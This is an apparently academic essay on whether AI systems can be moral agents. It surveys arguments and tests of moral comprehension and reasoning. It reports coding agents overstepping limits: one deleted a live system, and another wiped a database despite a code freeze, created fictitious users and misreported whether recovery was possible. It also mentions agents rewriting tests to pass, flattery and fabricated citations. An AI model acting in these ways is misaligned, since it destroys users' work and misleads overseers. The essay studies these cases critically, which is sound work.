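A coding model may run tests before submitting its work partly because attempts that included testing scored well in training, which is more than imitation. But a rat can also learn to press a lever because pressing it brings food, and few people would say the rat has committed itself to anything.

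Keshet accepts that a compatibilist may define freedom as responsiveness to reasons, but he denies that language models respond to reasons, because statistical correlations govern what they do. This doesn't follow, because a system can respond to reasons even if its workings can be described without mentioning them. A neuroscientist could describe the clerk who took the bribe entirely in terms of firing neurons, and it would still be true that she would have refused money from a children's hospital.

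His example about promises is more persuasive. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another defend breaking them, with no means of reconciling the two. A user who shows the model both answers can get it to revise one, but the next conversation starts without that revision unless some software saves it. A person remains bound by a promise after making it, and can later be ashamed of having broken it.

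### Ends that other people set

A third argument is shorter, and probably the most common outside philosophy.

1. An agent is morally autonomous only if it has ends of its own.
2. An AI system only serves ends that its makers and users give it.
3. So an AI system isn't morally autonomous.

The second premise fits how computer scientists talk. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) includes a 1999 definition in which agents act autonomously "in order to meet their design objectives". *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) points to an older sense of "agent" from law and economics, in which an agent is someone who acts for another person and serves that person's purposes.

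That older sense shows what is wrong with the argument. An estate agent serves her clients' ends at work. If a client asks her to hide a crack in the foundations, she can refuse, and if she agrees, the buyer can blame her. She has other ends by which she can judge the client's request. So the argument must show both that an AI system serves ends that came from someone else and that it has no basis for refusing them.

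Language models do refuse some requests. A defender of the argument can answer that developers trained them to refuse, so a refusal only serves the developer's ends over the user's. But this answer relies on the claim that the system's values came from outside, which is the manipulation argument again.

Some philosophers point out that AI systems only act when prompted. Sven Nyholm concluded in 2018 that their agency is best understood as a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and manage. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List replies that such a system may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He adds that a drone could guard a coastline for months and respond to threats that nobody had defined in advance. The instruction that started the drone doesn't show who chose its actions months later.

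It may be impossible to say what a system's ends are without first choosing how to look at it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They argue from the standpoint of reinforcement learning that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame of reference, an idea that resembles Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction. If they are right, whether the shop's chatbot aims to help customers or to produce the kind of answer that scored well may depend on the frame. That would be as much a problem for the claim that all its ends are borrowed as for the claim that some are its own.

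### Whether current systems respond to reasons

All three arguments leave open the compatibilist's question of whether the system would act differently if it had good reason to. List sets out three conditions for an AI system to have free will. It must be an agent with something like beliefs and goals, have more than one option, and have beliefs and goals that make the difference to what it does. The last condition means that the system would not have acted as it did without the goal, and with the goal would do the same in similar circumstances.

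List thinks that a deterministic program can have options. Someone who knew every number in the computer could work out the one output it would produce. But if we describe the system only as an assistant that has read the records and wants to keep the customer, more than one answer is compatible with the description. He applies this argument only where treating the system as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat and a chess computer don't qualify, because simpler explanations work just as well.

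In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela claims that generative AI already meets all three conditions, based on a study of two agents that run on language models. List is more cautious about current systems. He also thinks that free will in his sense isn't enough for moral responsibility, because great apes probably have it but largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

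Fischer and Ravizza require more than List does. They hold that a responsible agent must recognise a reasonably wide range of reasons, including some moral ones, and be able to act on them. The invented chatbot shows how to test for this. If the probability of a false "Yes" falls when the customer mentions a hospital appointment, a tester can try a funeral and a job interview, reword each message, and then try a customer who merely lives across the road from a hospital. If the model is responding to the reason, a false "Yes" will become less likely for the funeral and the interview but not for the customer who lives near the hospital. The pattern will be reversed if the model is responding to the word "hospital".

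When the reasons are practical, current systems would pass many tests like this. A coding agent will usually change its plan when its code fails a test, and the change will depend on which test failed. These systems are less reliable when the wording of a prompt changes, and List mentions this instability as a serious objection to crediting them with beliefs. But he also cites a 2023 finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models had learned representations of places and dates that stayed much the same when the prompts varied. This counts against the idea that nothing inside these systems is stable enough to be a belief, though a stable representation of where a city is doesn't show that a model responds stably to moral reasons.

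Fischer and Ravizza also thought that an agent's way of deciding must be her own, which for them depends partly on her history. As she grows up, she comes to see herself as the source of what she does and as someone others can fairly blame, and she has to base this view on evidence. If developers trained a language model to write "I take full responsibility" after every error, the sentence is no evidence that the model sees itself in that way. Responsiveness to reasons can be tested from outside, and current systems have it in part, but nobody has a good test yet for this kind of ownership.

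### Agents that exceed their instructions

When an AI agent does something its user never asked for, it can seem to be making its own decisions. Medsker and Virmani describe two such cases, drawing on press reports and an incident database. In one, from December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their cloud costs. Without asking anyone, it deleted the whole live system and began to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error", saying the engineer's permissions had been too broad.

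The other case involved a Replit coding agent that Jason Lemkin tried out over twelve days in 2025. On the ninth day the agent wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it not to touch live data and had frozen all changes to the code. It also created more than 4,000 fictitious users. When he asked whether he could get the data back, it told him the usual method wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

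Both agents had plenty of functional autonomy, since each took a series of consequential steps without approval. Kiro doesn't seem to have departed from its goal. Deleting the system was one way to get rid of the defect, though no engineer would have wanted it done that way.

The Replit agent broke an explicit rule. If it had considered the rule and rejected it on principle, that would be some evidence of moral autonomy. But the instruction may have had too little influence on its output by the ninth day, or the model may have failed to connect the rule with the command it was about to run. The deletion of the database doesn't show which of these happened. Medsker and Virmani say the agent lied about the recovery, but it may have produced a false sentence for the same reason the shop's chatbot sometimes says "Yes".

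Disobedience is a poor test of moral autonomy. A nurse who follows a protocol because she has thought about it and judges it right is governing herself, even though she does exactly what the hospital tells her. A lorry that rolls down a hill after its brakes fail is out of its driver's control, but it is not governing itself. Lemkin had given the agent a very good reason not to delete the database, but it deleted the database anyway. If anything, this is evidence that the agent does not respond to reasons.

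## Whether AI systems comprehend what matters morally

A system can respond to a moral reason only if it picks that reason out from the other information it has. Suppose Ethan, a volunteer at a cat rescue, visits a family to see whether their home would suit a cat. It has rained recently, and he can hear a train. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The three young children are thin, their clothes have holes in them, and they try to hug him. Ethan tells the shelter that the home isn't suitable. He also describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to mention it to anyone else. Should he do anything more?

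Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, put this story to six language models. A person with moral comprehension would notice without a hint that the children may be neglected, and would disregard the rain and the train. She could explain that the possible neglect matters more than the boss's instruction because young children can't get help for themselves. She could also apply the same reasoning to a new case, such as an electrician who comes to mend a socket and finds a confused old man living without heating.

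A program can repeat accepted verdicts without doing any of this. After processing enough similar stories and most people's answers to them, it might produce "tell social services" because the wording was familiar. Kilov and colleagues compare this with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying a number always makes it bigger. They cite a 2022 study in which Albrecht and colleagues tested models that had outscored people on a collection of ethical questions. The researchers could reverse a model's verdict by rewording the question without changing its moral content.

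### Whether understanding requires a human life

Some philosophers think that no test score could show that a language model understands morality. Bernd Carsten Stahl, who works on the ethics of computing, argued in 2004 that computers can't grasp the meaning of the information they process, and so can reflect on morality only in the most basic sense. On his view, moral meaning requires taking part in a "form of life", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the shared patterns of activity and response that make language intelligible. A child learns what a promise is when her father forgets to take her swimming, or when she breaks her word and her sister stops speaking to her. A language model has processed a vast number of sentences about promises but has never been let down when someone broke one.

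Functionalists hold that understanding depends on what someone can do with what she has learned, however she learned it. Someone who understands promises can tell a promise from a prediction, recognise when circumstances release someone from a promise, and see who suffers if it is broken. People acquire these abilities by living with other people, but functionalists see no reason why that must be the only way. A historian, for example, can understand a medieval oath of loyalty without having sworn one.

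Stahl's defenders can fairly point out that the historian has made plenty of other promises, which makes the comparison with a language model much weaker. But they still have to explain what a model can't do because it hasn't taken part in human life. Researchers can test for any such inability. Without one, it is hard to see why taking part is a component of understanding and not just the usual way to get it. Some would answer that the missing component is feeling, but then the argument is about sentience.

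### Whether a model's meanings are borrowed

Critics' second argument is that a model's sentence about hungry children is about children only because people wrote the text it learned from, built the model and now read its output. Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness derived intentionality. Keshet's thermometer is another example, since its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way.

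John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is meant to show that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for matching one string of characters with another. People outside think his replies come from a Chinese speaker, but he has no idea what the characters mean. Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one component, like a single brain cell, which does not understand Chinese either, and that what matters is whether the whole system understands it.

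Functionalists can also point to cases in which no human reads what an AI writes. Suppose an AI agent managing a hospital's prescriptions notes that a patient is allergic to penicillin. Six hours later, it cancels an order because of that note, which no human has read. A functionalist would say that the note is about the allergy because of how the agent uses it, and that no reader has to supply the meaning.

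This reply has limited force, because a thermostat's reading also changes the heating while everyone is asleep, and few people think the thermostat understands cold. Functionalists therefore need to say how much a system must be able to do with its internal states to count as understanding something. For moral comprehension, a reasonable minimum is what Ethan's case requires: noticing the children, explaining why they matter and recognising the same consideration in other situations.

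### Whether people have to grant the model a place

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, would reject any such list of abilities. He draws on Robert Brandom, for whom making an assertion means taking on a commitment. If a nurse says that a patient can go home, a doctor may ask her why, and the patient may blame her if she had no good grounds. Each of them keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they were entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. When a chatbot produces the same sentence, only the people keep score. They decide whether the sentence counts as a reason and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

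Fenoglio concludes that people confer standing in a normative practice, and that a system can't acquire it by becoming more capable. He applies this to evidence that models can report on their own internal states. In one experiment, Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model reported it. Models sometimes did, though very unreliably. Fenoglio accepts the result but says it establishes only a causal link between a state and a report. The report would become a commitment only if others could challenge it and impose some consequence on the system for getting it wrong. He leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system in that position.

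A functionalist can accept all of this and still deny that it settles whether a model comprehends anything. Courts in parts of the United States once refused to hear Black witnesses testify against white defendants. Those witnesses had no standing in the courtroom, but they understood what they had seen and why it was wrong. Fenoglio could rightly reply that, unlike a chatbot, they held one another to account outside the courtroom. Even so, the example shows that a person's comprehension doesn't disappear when the people in charge refuse to recognise it.

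Fenoglio acknowledges that no behaviour could satisfy his criterion, so we can't use his argument to predict whether a model would notice Ethan's hungry children. The argument is much stronger when applied to answerability. If a chatbot gives Ethan bad advice, demanding that it justify itself won't remedy anything, because it has nothing at stake.

### Why good ratings are weak evidence

People often like models' moral advice. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked students in an introductory philosophy course why ten acts, such as holding a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs, were or were not wrong. The researchers paired each of the best student answers with one from OpenAI's GPT-4. Almost 300 American adults then compared the answers in each pair, without knowing that a computer had written half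 of them. They rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the responder seemed.

After learning that one answer in each pair came from a computer, participants identified the computer's answers more often than chance. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized these answers because they seemed better than a person's. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people rated advice from the later GPT-4o slightly above that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column.

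Ratings like these don't measure comprehension, because a rater sees only the finished text. Someone who copied out a philosopher's answer word for word would get the philosopher's rating even if they understood none of it. Style can also affect the ratings, and GPT-4's answers were longer than the students' (an average of 405 characters against 324) even though the researchers had told the model to be brief. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) add that people sense a mind behind coherent and emotionally expressive language, just as they see faces in clouds. They call this linguistic pareidolia. The ratings do show that many people find the advice acceptable, which is useful to know when deciding whether to offer such advice to the public.

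### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, published a paper in *Nature* on how to determine whether AI systems comprehend what matters morally. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is giving such outputs on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that talk of AI's "moral expertise" presumes a capacity that nobody yet has tests for. Haas and colleagues think competence matters in practice because it is likely to be the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale, for instance if a hospital wanted its help in allocating organs. They describe three obstacles to measuring competence.

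Haas and colleagues call one of these the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Models are trained on so much of the internet that their training data probably includes most of the standard moral test questions, along with discussions of the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that a model can't answer by resemblance to old ones. One of their examples involves artificial insemination that makes a father his child's half-brother. This can happen when an infertile man's own father donates the sperm. A model that relied on resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest, although no relatives have had sex or conceived a child together.

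They also want testers to ask the same question in several forms, because small changes in form can change a model's answer. In one case they cite, models gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

The second obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are hiding her surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose writing each test question with parts that testers can swap, some morally relevant and others not. In Ethan's case, a tester could replace the train with an aeroplane, which shouldn't change the answer. She could then make the children well fed and say they are wearing old clothes because they have been painting a fence. If the model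 still advised Ethan to call social services, it was probably responding to the ragged clothes rather than to signs of neglect.

The last obstacle is pluralism, meaning that people disagree about which considerations are relevant. The day of the week, which makes no difference to whether a lie is wrong, matters a great deal to an observant Jew whose employer asks her to work on a Saturday. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can remove this problem, and they suggest that an international effort may have to develop separate evaluations for different cultures.

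Swapping parts of a question is a good way to test the "because" in their definition of competence, much like varying the customer's reasons in the shop chatbot example. Someone could still object that a model might pass by learning which facts people usually treat as relevant. But if it could identify the relevant facts across a wide range of new kinds of cases, a functionalist would say that this ability is comprehension, and the critics would have to return to arguments like Stahl's. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. His doubt about current systems is also provisional, by his own argument about missing tests.

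### Burying what matters among irrelevant details

Kilov and colleagues had already tried to test one component of competence, which they call moral sensitivity. They objected that most test stories make it too easy for the model to spot what matters morally. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, so everything left in the story matters. The writer also uses words such as "steal" and "lie", and ends by asking the reader to choose between two options.

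Their first experiment used twelve stories of this kind from earlier research. In one, a man called Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. In another, a technology reviewer has to decide whether to criticise a harmful product in public. The researchers put the stories to six models: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. They also recruited 22 members of the public, each of whom answered questions about three of the stories. Every respondent had to do five things:

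- name up to five morally relevant features of the situation;
- divide 100 points among them according to their importance;
- give a reason why each one mattered;
- recommend an action;
- say what further information would help.

The researchers then showed pairs of answers to 590 other people, who didn't know which came from a model. For each of the five tasks, these raters chose the better answer. From their choices, the researchers estimated a score $\beta$ for each respondent type, using a standard method called the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that raters prefer $i$'s answer to $j$'s is

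$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

Kilov and colleagues gave the public's answers a score of zero. A model that scores 0.33 would therefore beat the public's answers about 58% of the time, and one that scores −0.35 would beat them about 41% of the time.

For the second experiment, they wanted stories that could not have been in any model's training data. They took 30 from an unpublished collection, used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant details, and asked an expert in moral philosophy to choose the best twelve, which include Ethan's visit. The same six models, 22 new members of the public and a group of professional philosophers answered, and another 586 people compared the answers. The table gives every score that differed from the public's by more than chance would easily explain.

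| Task | Standard stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o 0.33, o1 0.24, DeepSeek 0.17, Claude 0.14 | Claude −0.35, Gemini −0.21, DeepSeek −0.14 |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o 0.28, o1 0.25, Claude 0.18 | Claude −0.34, Gemini −0.17 |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 0.18 | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 0.20 | None |
| Spotting missing information | DeepSeek 0.22, Llama 0.20, GPT-4o 0.17, Gemini 0.16 | Gemini better than the public |

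On the standard stories, no model did worse than the public at anything. On the new stories, three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and the other three lost any advantage they had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly better than the public to clearly worse. The models held up much better at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. Kilov and colleagues infer that standard tests overestimate models' moral reasoning because they remove the need to work out what is relevant.

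That inference is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the irrelevant details. The second set of stories was also new, described different situations and went to different raters. Most of these raters lived in Britain, while most of the first group lived in North America. The scores only measure a model's distance from the public's answers, so a better batch of human answers would also have lowered them. The researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used the first answer each model gave, which favoured the humans in both experiments.

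Raters didn't prefer the moral philosophers' answers to the public's on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may be no better than anyone else at spotting what matters in a family quarrel. Or lay raters may be unable to recognise a better analysis, in which case their verdicts on the models are less informative too.

### Later models and harder cases

Kilov and colleagues revised their paper in March 2026, but the six models in it date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Seth Lazar, a co-author, now thinks twelve stories were too few. His later essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes a follow-up with 1,000 cases. His team asked newer models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then added distractions, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat transcript, and asked again. The two lists largely matched. The distractions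 were not trivial, since a very small model, with half a billion parameters, completely lost track of the features when they were added.

This is good evidence that irrelevant details no longer distract the best models. It is weaker evidence that they comprehend the cases, because the team compared each model's second list with its own first list rather than with a person's. A model that overlooked the children in the plain version of Ethan's story could overlook them again in the cluttered version and still get a perfect score. Lazar says that moral sensitivity in written stories "basically seems solved" on this test, but he acknowledges that the test may be too easy.

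The evidence on whether models can carry a moral point from one case to another is older. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary from MINT Lab, Kilov and Lazar's research group, describes a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about general moral values and another about particular wrongs. In humans, answers to the first explained 17% to 38% of the variation in answers to the second, compared with 1% to 10% in the models. So a model might strongly endorse compassion in general but show hardly any sign of it when judging a particular act of cruelty. Both models are now several generations old. The human figures are also low enough to suggest that people don't apply their stated values very consistently.

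Lazar also points out that anyone who reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already made most of the decisions about what matters. His group has therefore labelled the morally relevant features of 190 first-person video clips, which contain far more irrelevant detail than a written summary. The group does not yet have human scores for comparison.

Even with the cluttered stories, Kilov and colleagues gave each model a large hint by telling it to expect questions about a story's moral aspects. The follow-up also asked for morally relevant features. Ethan had no such hint. He went to the house to find out whether it would suit a cat, and he had to notice the children while thinking about something else. An AI agent that handles adoption forms for the shelter would be in the same position if a form mentioned, among forty other things, that the children hadn't eaten since the day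 before. Lazar suggests testing whether a model can find something morally important in records of real agents' work.

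## Whether moral reasoning governs what AI systems do

An AI agent reviewing a family's application to adopt a kitten might notice that the children hadn't eaten since the day before, write that this matters more than anything else in the file, and then approve the application without telling anyone. By a functionalist's standard, the agent would have understood the problem, but its understanding would not have affected what it did. Normative reasoning also requires weighing what ought to be done and acting on the conclusion because of the reasons for it.

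### Doing the right thing for the right reason

If one man gives Mary flowers to cheer her up and another gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous, only the first man is generous. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) applies this distinction between motives to weapons that choose their own targets.

Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopath who joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, while his country is defending itself against an invasion. He kills only enemy soldiers and uses no more force than the laws of war allow, but he never treats another person's suffering as a reason against doing anything. Purves and colleagues think that anyone troubled by sending him to war should be just as troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

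1. Anyone who decides whether another person lives or dies in war ought to act for the right reasons, even if the decision itself is correct.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must have some attitude to it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such attitudes.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting it make these decisions, however accurate it is.

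Purves and colleagues allow that other considerations could outweigh this objection, such as the weapon making far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) compares a soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks a wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that does so 5% of the time. Choosing the soldier for his good motives would mean accepting four times the error rate. Real soldiers may also have bad motives. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) defends a preference for weapons that can't act for the wrong reasons over soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the objection unsound.

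These replies mostly concern whether an army should use the weapon, but premise 3 matters more for moral agency. Purves and colleagues also argued that no computer could exercise moral judgement, because programmers would have to reduce it to a list of rules and no such list could be complete. *Should we stop killer robots* points out that machines can avoid this problem by learning their own principles from examples. Language models have made this reply much stronger. But premise 3 could still be true of them, because a system could learn the right verdicts from examples without treating anything as a reason.

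Motives usually affect behaviour in some situations, even if they make no difference in the case at hand. The sociopath spares prisoners because he was ordered to, and he would shoot them if ordered to. A soldier who spares them because they are helpless has a reason to refuse that order. To find out why someone follows a norm, we can look for situations in which the possible reasons support different acts.

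### How training installs norms

When developers train a chatbot on people's comparisons of answers, they first train a second model, known as a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score $r$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other, by the same formula that Kilov and colleagues used to compare models with the public. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to read his ex-girlfriend's private messages. If a refusal scores 2 and a set of instructions scores 0.5, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the refusal is about 82%. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so as to increase

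$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0).$$

Here $y$ is an answer drawn from the chatbot, and $D$ measures how far its current probabilities $\pi$ have moved from its starting probabilities $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Without this penalty, training might push the chatbot towards strange text that happened to score well.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use feedback from models. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method that starts from a list of written principles. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and the developers train the reward model on these comparisons instead of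 human ones.

The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer than those early lists. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping make weapons that could cause mass casualties, but most of it explains how Claude should weigh competing considerations, and why. Anthropic uses the document to generate training examples and rank possible answers. A model that learns the reason for a norm may apply the norm more sensibly to cases nobody foresaw.

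When a program does the scoring, moral norms may not affect the score at all. If a coding agent's score depends only on whether the tests pass, the agent can score equally well by fixing the bug or by rewriting the tests. Training will then reinforce whichever the agent happened to try.

All of these methods reward what a model writes or does, and the same behaviour can have different causes. One chatbot might refuse to help the man because reading the messages would wrong his ex-girlfriend, and another because his message contains the word "ex-girlfriend", but both would get the same reward. If the developers add a request from a man who wants to return his ex-girlfriend's books, only the second chatbot will wrongly refuse, and training will correct it. Varied examples therefore make crude substitutes for a reason less likely, though subtler ones might remain. Rewarding a model for explaining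 its refusal doesn't solve the problem either, since the model could learn to write the explanation separately from whatever causes the refusal.

### The argument that an optimiser can't be bound by a norm

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that better training could never make such a system act because of a norm. For Sarma, a rule might forbid one particular output, whereas a norm, such as "don't assert anything without enough evidence", also applies to situations that nobody has listed. On this account, a system needs two capacities to be governed by norms.

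- Incommensurability means that the system treats some boundaries as limits, not as values to trade against others on a single scale.
- Apophatic responsiveness means that the system stops when it is about to cross such a boundary, even if carrying on has the highest expected score.

Sarma gives the example of an aeroplane whose instruments contradict one another in a storm. The autopilot keeps calculating the best course from the faulty readings. The human pilot feels alarm and stops, because she ought not to carry on with instruments like these.

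Sarma thinks this alarm can't itself be reasoning. If a system's reasoning is failing, any check that depends on the same reasoning may be failing too, and a check on that check would have the same problem. Something outside the reasoning has to interrupt it, as pain makes someone pull her hand off a hot stove before she thinks about it.

Training from human feedback seems to make both capacities impossible, because it combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score. In Sarma's example, accuracy is worth 100 points and user satisfaction 10. The system will give up accuracy once doing so brings 101 points of satisfaction. A person bound by a norm of honesty doesn't lie just because it would please the listener enough. Sarma argues that the system also can't stop, because it always moves to whichever option scores highest.

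Sarma attributes several familiar failures to this design. Models flatter users because they trade truth for approval, and they invent facts because they keep answering when they should stop. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. They had asked it whether the cases were real, and it had said they were. Sarma argues that training a model to refuse only attaches a heavy penalty to certain answers, which a clever prompt can outweigh, and that a separate safety filter doesn't help either, because it controls the model from outside.

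But putting values on a single scale doesn't make all of them tradeable. If satisfaction can never contribute more than 10 points, no answer can earn the 101 points needed to outweigh accuracy. Designers could also compare answers on accuracy first and use satisfaction only to break ties. Sarma replies that such a system needs a threshold for when an answer is accurate enough to move on to satisfaction, and that accuracy becomes tradeable at that threshold. This may be true of values that come in degrees, but a norm against forging signatures needs no threshold, because an act either is a forgery or isn't.

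Sarma also overlooks the difference between training a model and running it. The argument concerns systems in which maximising some objective determines every step, but a finished chatbot isn't scored as it runs. It relies on whatever mechanisms training produced. One of these might reliably stop it from continuing when it represents an act as forbidden, and only examining the model could show whether one does. Sarma objects that any such representation must be turned into a number before it affects the output, but a person's refusal also depends on quantities, such as how fast her nerve cells fire.

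Human beings are a difficult case for the argument. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, and some neuroscientists describe the brain as constantly minimising a quantity related to prediction error. Sarma replies that evolution left people with mechanisms that follow their own logic, so a manager chasing profits can still stop when she sees that she would have to cheat. But training might also have left a language model with mechanisms of its own. As for the brain, Sarma says that almost any behaviour can be described as optimisation, so the description can't show what architecture produces it. This is a good reply, but it applies equally to describing a language model as an optimiser.

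Sarma's two conditions may also be the wrong ones. A strict utilitarian puts every value on one scale and would break any promise for a large enough benefit, but she is still a moral agent. Pulling a hand off a stove is a reflex, not an action taken for a reason. If a nurse refuses to give an injection, her refusal is more than a reflex because it depends on reasoning that the dose would kill the patient.

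Sarma's claim that trained refusals give way under pressure is more convincing. It doesn't depend on the rest of the argument, and researchers can test it on one system at a time. They can't test for the alarm in the same way, because Sarma holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks it but never that a system has it. By that standard, nobody could show that another person has it either.

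### Marking a model's reasoning

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built *MoReBench* (2025) to assess how models reason about moral dilemmas, regardless of the answer they reach. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In about three-fifths of the dilemmas, the model advises someone, such as a person wondering whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In the rest, the model must itself decide what to do, for example as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

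The researchers tested 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas and assessed their thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. For some commercial models, they could get only a summary of this text. They used GPT-oss-120b, one of the 14 models, to check whether each trace, including its own, met each criterion. The table gives the percentage of criteria that selected models satisfied.

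| Model | Identifying what matters | Weighing it logically | Helping to resolve the dilemma | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

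The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations against each other. Scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge did not predict how well a model would do. Within several model families, smaller models scored higher than larger ones, perhaps because the smaller models wrote out more of their intermediate steps, which gave the marker more to credit.

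These scores are better than they look, because a good analysis can leave many of the criteria unmet. Experts wrote analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, at about 500 words each, and even their high-quality analyses averaged only 0.53 out of 1. Other experts then argued for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55. The similar scores suggest that the criteria don't favour one verdict over another.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the human experts had done, and checked how many of the experts' points appeared in each model's list. Claude Opus 4.6's lists captured 89.0% of the experts' content, while its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored 70.9%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 88.0% and 68.2%. Mistral 7B, a very small and much older model, captured 85.7% in its lists but scored only 54.1%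 for its answers. So the models could list many considerations that they had left out of their answers.

Zhu and Lazar also compared a larger set of models with the experts and found 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the experts made. Many of the points only the models made concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. The experts had slightly more points of their own about consequences than the models did.

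Zhu and Lazar then looked for faults in the experts' criteria. *MoReBench* had told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the 44% of criteria that seemed too specific, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than the original results suggested.

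The comparison of lists with answers supports this conclusion, because a model may be able to identify a consideration that it didn't mention. The rewriting is weaker evidence, because more general criteria are easier to meet and two of the models being assessed did the rewriting. Afterwards, the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. The tiny model may reason almost as well, or the revised test may be too easy to distinguish good reasoning from adequate reasoning.

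Developers have since released successors to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the other models in the table, so it doesn't show how well today's best systems do. But newer models didn't always score higher. On the original criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro's final answers scored 75.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 71.6. These scores can't be compared with those in the table, which are based on thinking traces.

How well a model argues also doesn't show what motivates it. *MoReBench* includes 150 dilemmas that models had to analyse using a particular moral theory. They averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics, 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism and 56.7% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. A model that can argue for Kant or Bentham on request may not be guided by either, just as a barrister can argue well for a client she thinks is guilty. Zhu and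 Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording

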